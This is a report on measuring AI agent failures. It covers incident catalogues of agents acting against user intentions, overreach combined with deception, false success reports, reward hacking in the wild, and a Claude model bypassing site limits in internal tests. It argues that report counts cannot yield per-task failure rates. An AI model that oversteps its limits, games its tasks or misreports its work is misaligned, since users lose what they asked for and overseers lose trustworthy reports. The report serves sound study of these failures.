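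Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. The police had flagged the tip as spam, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Even a company that studies its own model's behaviour can take a long time to notice an action that leaves no mark on the finished work. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

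METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, 25 of which combined overreach with deception. A list of cases can't show how often agents act this way. It also can't show what share of all overreach is deceptive, because METR looked specifically for deliberate misbehaviour.

### Why there is no rate per task

Ignored instructions and false reports are among the most common complaints in both studies that use detailed categories. The sources also agree that most known failures did limited harm. In Reward Hacking in the Wild, 78.8% of reports describe negligible damage or a recoverable loss, and 3.4% describe irreversible or critical harm.

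The Reddit and coding-session data seem to show opposite trends. Among the failures reported on Reddit, the share in which agents didn't follow instructions or plans fell from 31.4% to 20.7% between January 2025 and June 2026, while broken constraints made up a growing share of the episodes in coding sessions. Both trends could be real, because the categories differ and a share also depends on what else people complain about.

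None of these sources can say how often an agent fails per task, because the number of reports depends on several things at once:

**Reports = tasks × failure rate × chance of noticing × chance of reporting**

Suppose users file 30 reports after 1,000 tasks. If they notice half of all failures and report 60% of those they notice, the failure rate is 10%. If they notice only a tenth of failures and still report 60% of those, the failure rate is 50%.

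Nobody knows the number of tasks for Reddit or *Reward Hacking in the Wild*. Tang and colleagues know the number of sessions, but a session can contain many tasks, and they count only the problems that a developer noticed and mentioned. The judged transcripts don't rely on users noticing problems, but the headline rates cover only severe cases of two behaviours. Both sets of coding sessions come largely from people who share their work publicly.

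The measured rate also depends heavily on the counting rule. Tang and colleagues report that an earlier analysis of SWE-chat found user pushback in 41% of turns, while they used a stricter rule and counted about 5 episodes per 100 user messages in terminal sessions. Rates also differ between projects. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same project had at least one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session with none. An average across all projects would therefore be a poor guide for a developer whose project has unusually many episodes.

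To estimate a rate per task, researchers would need to take a random sample of the tasks people delegate and compare each outcome with what the principal wanted, whether or not anyone had complained. OverclaimBench and the studies of false success also check agents' reports against records without relying on complaints, but they use tasks that researchers chose.
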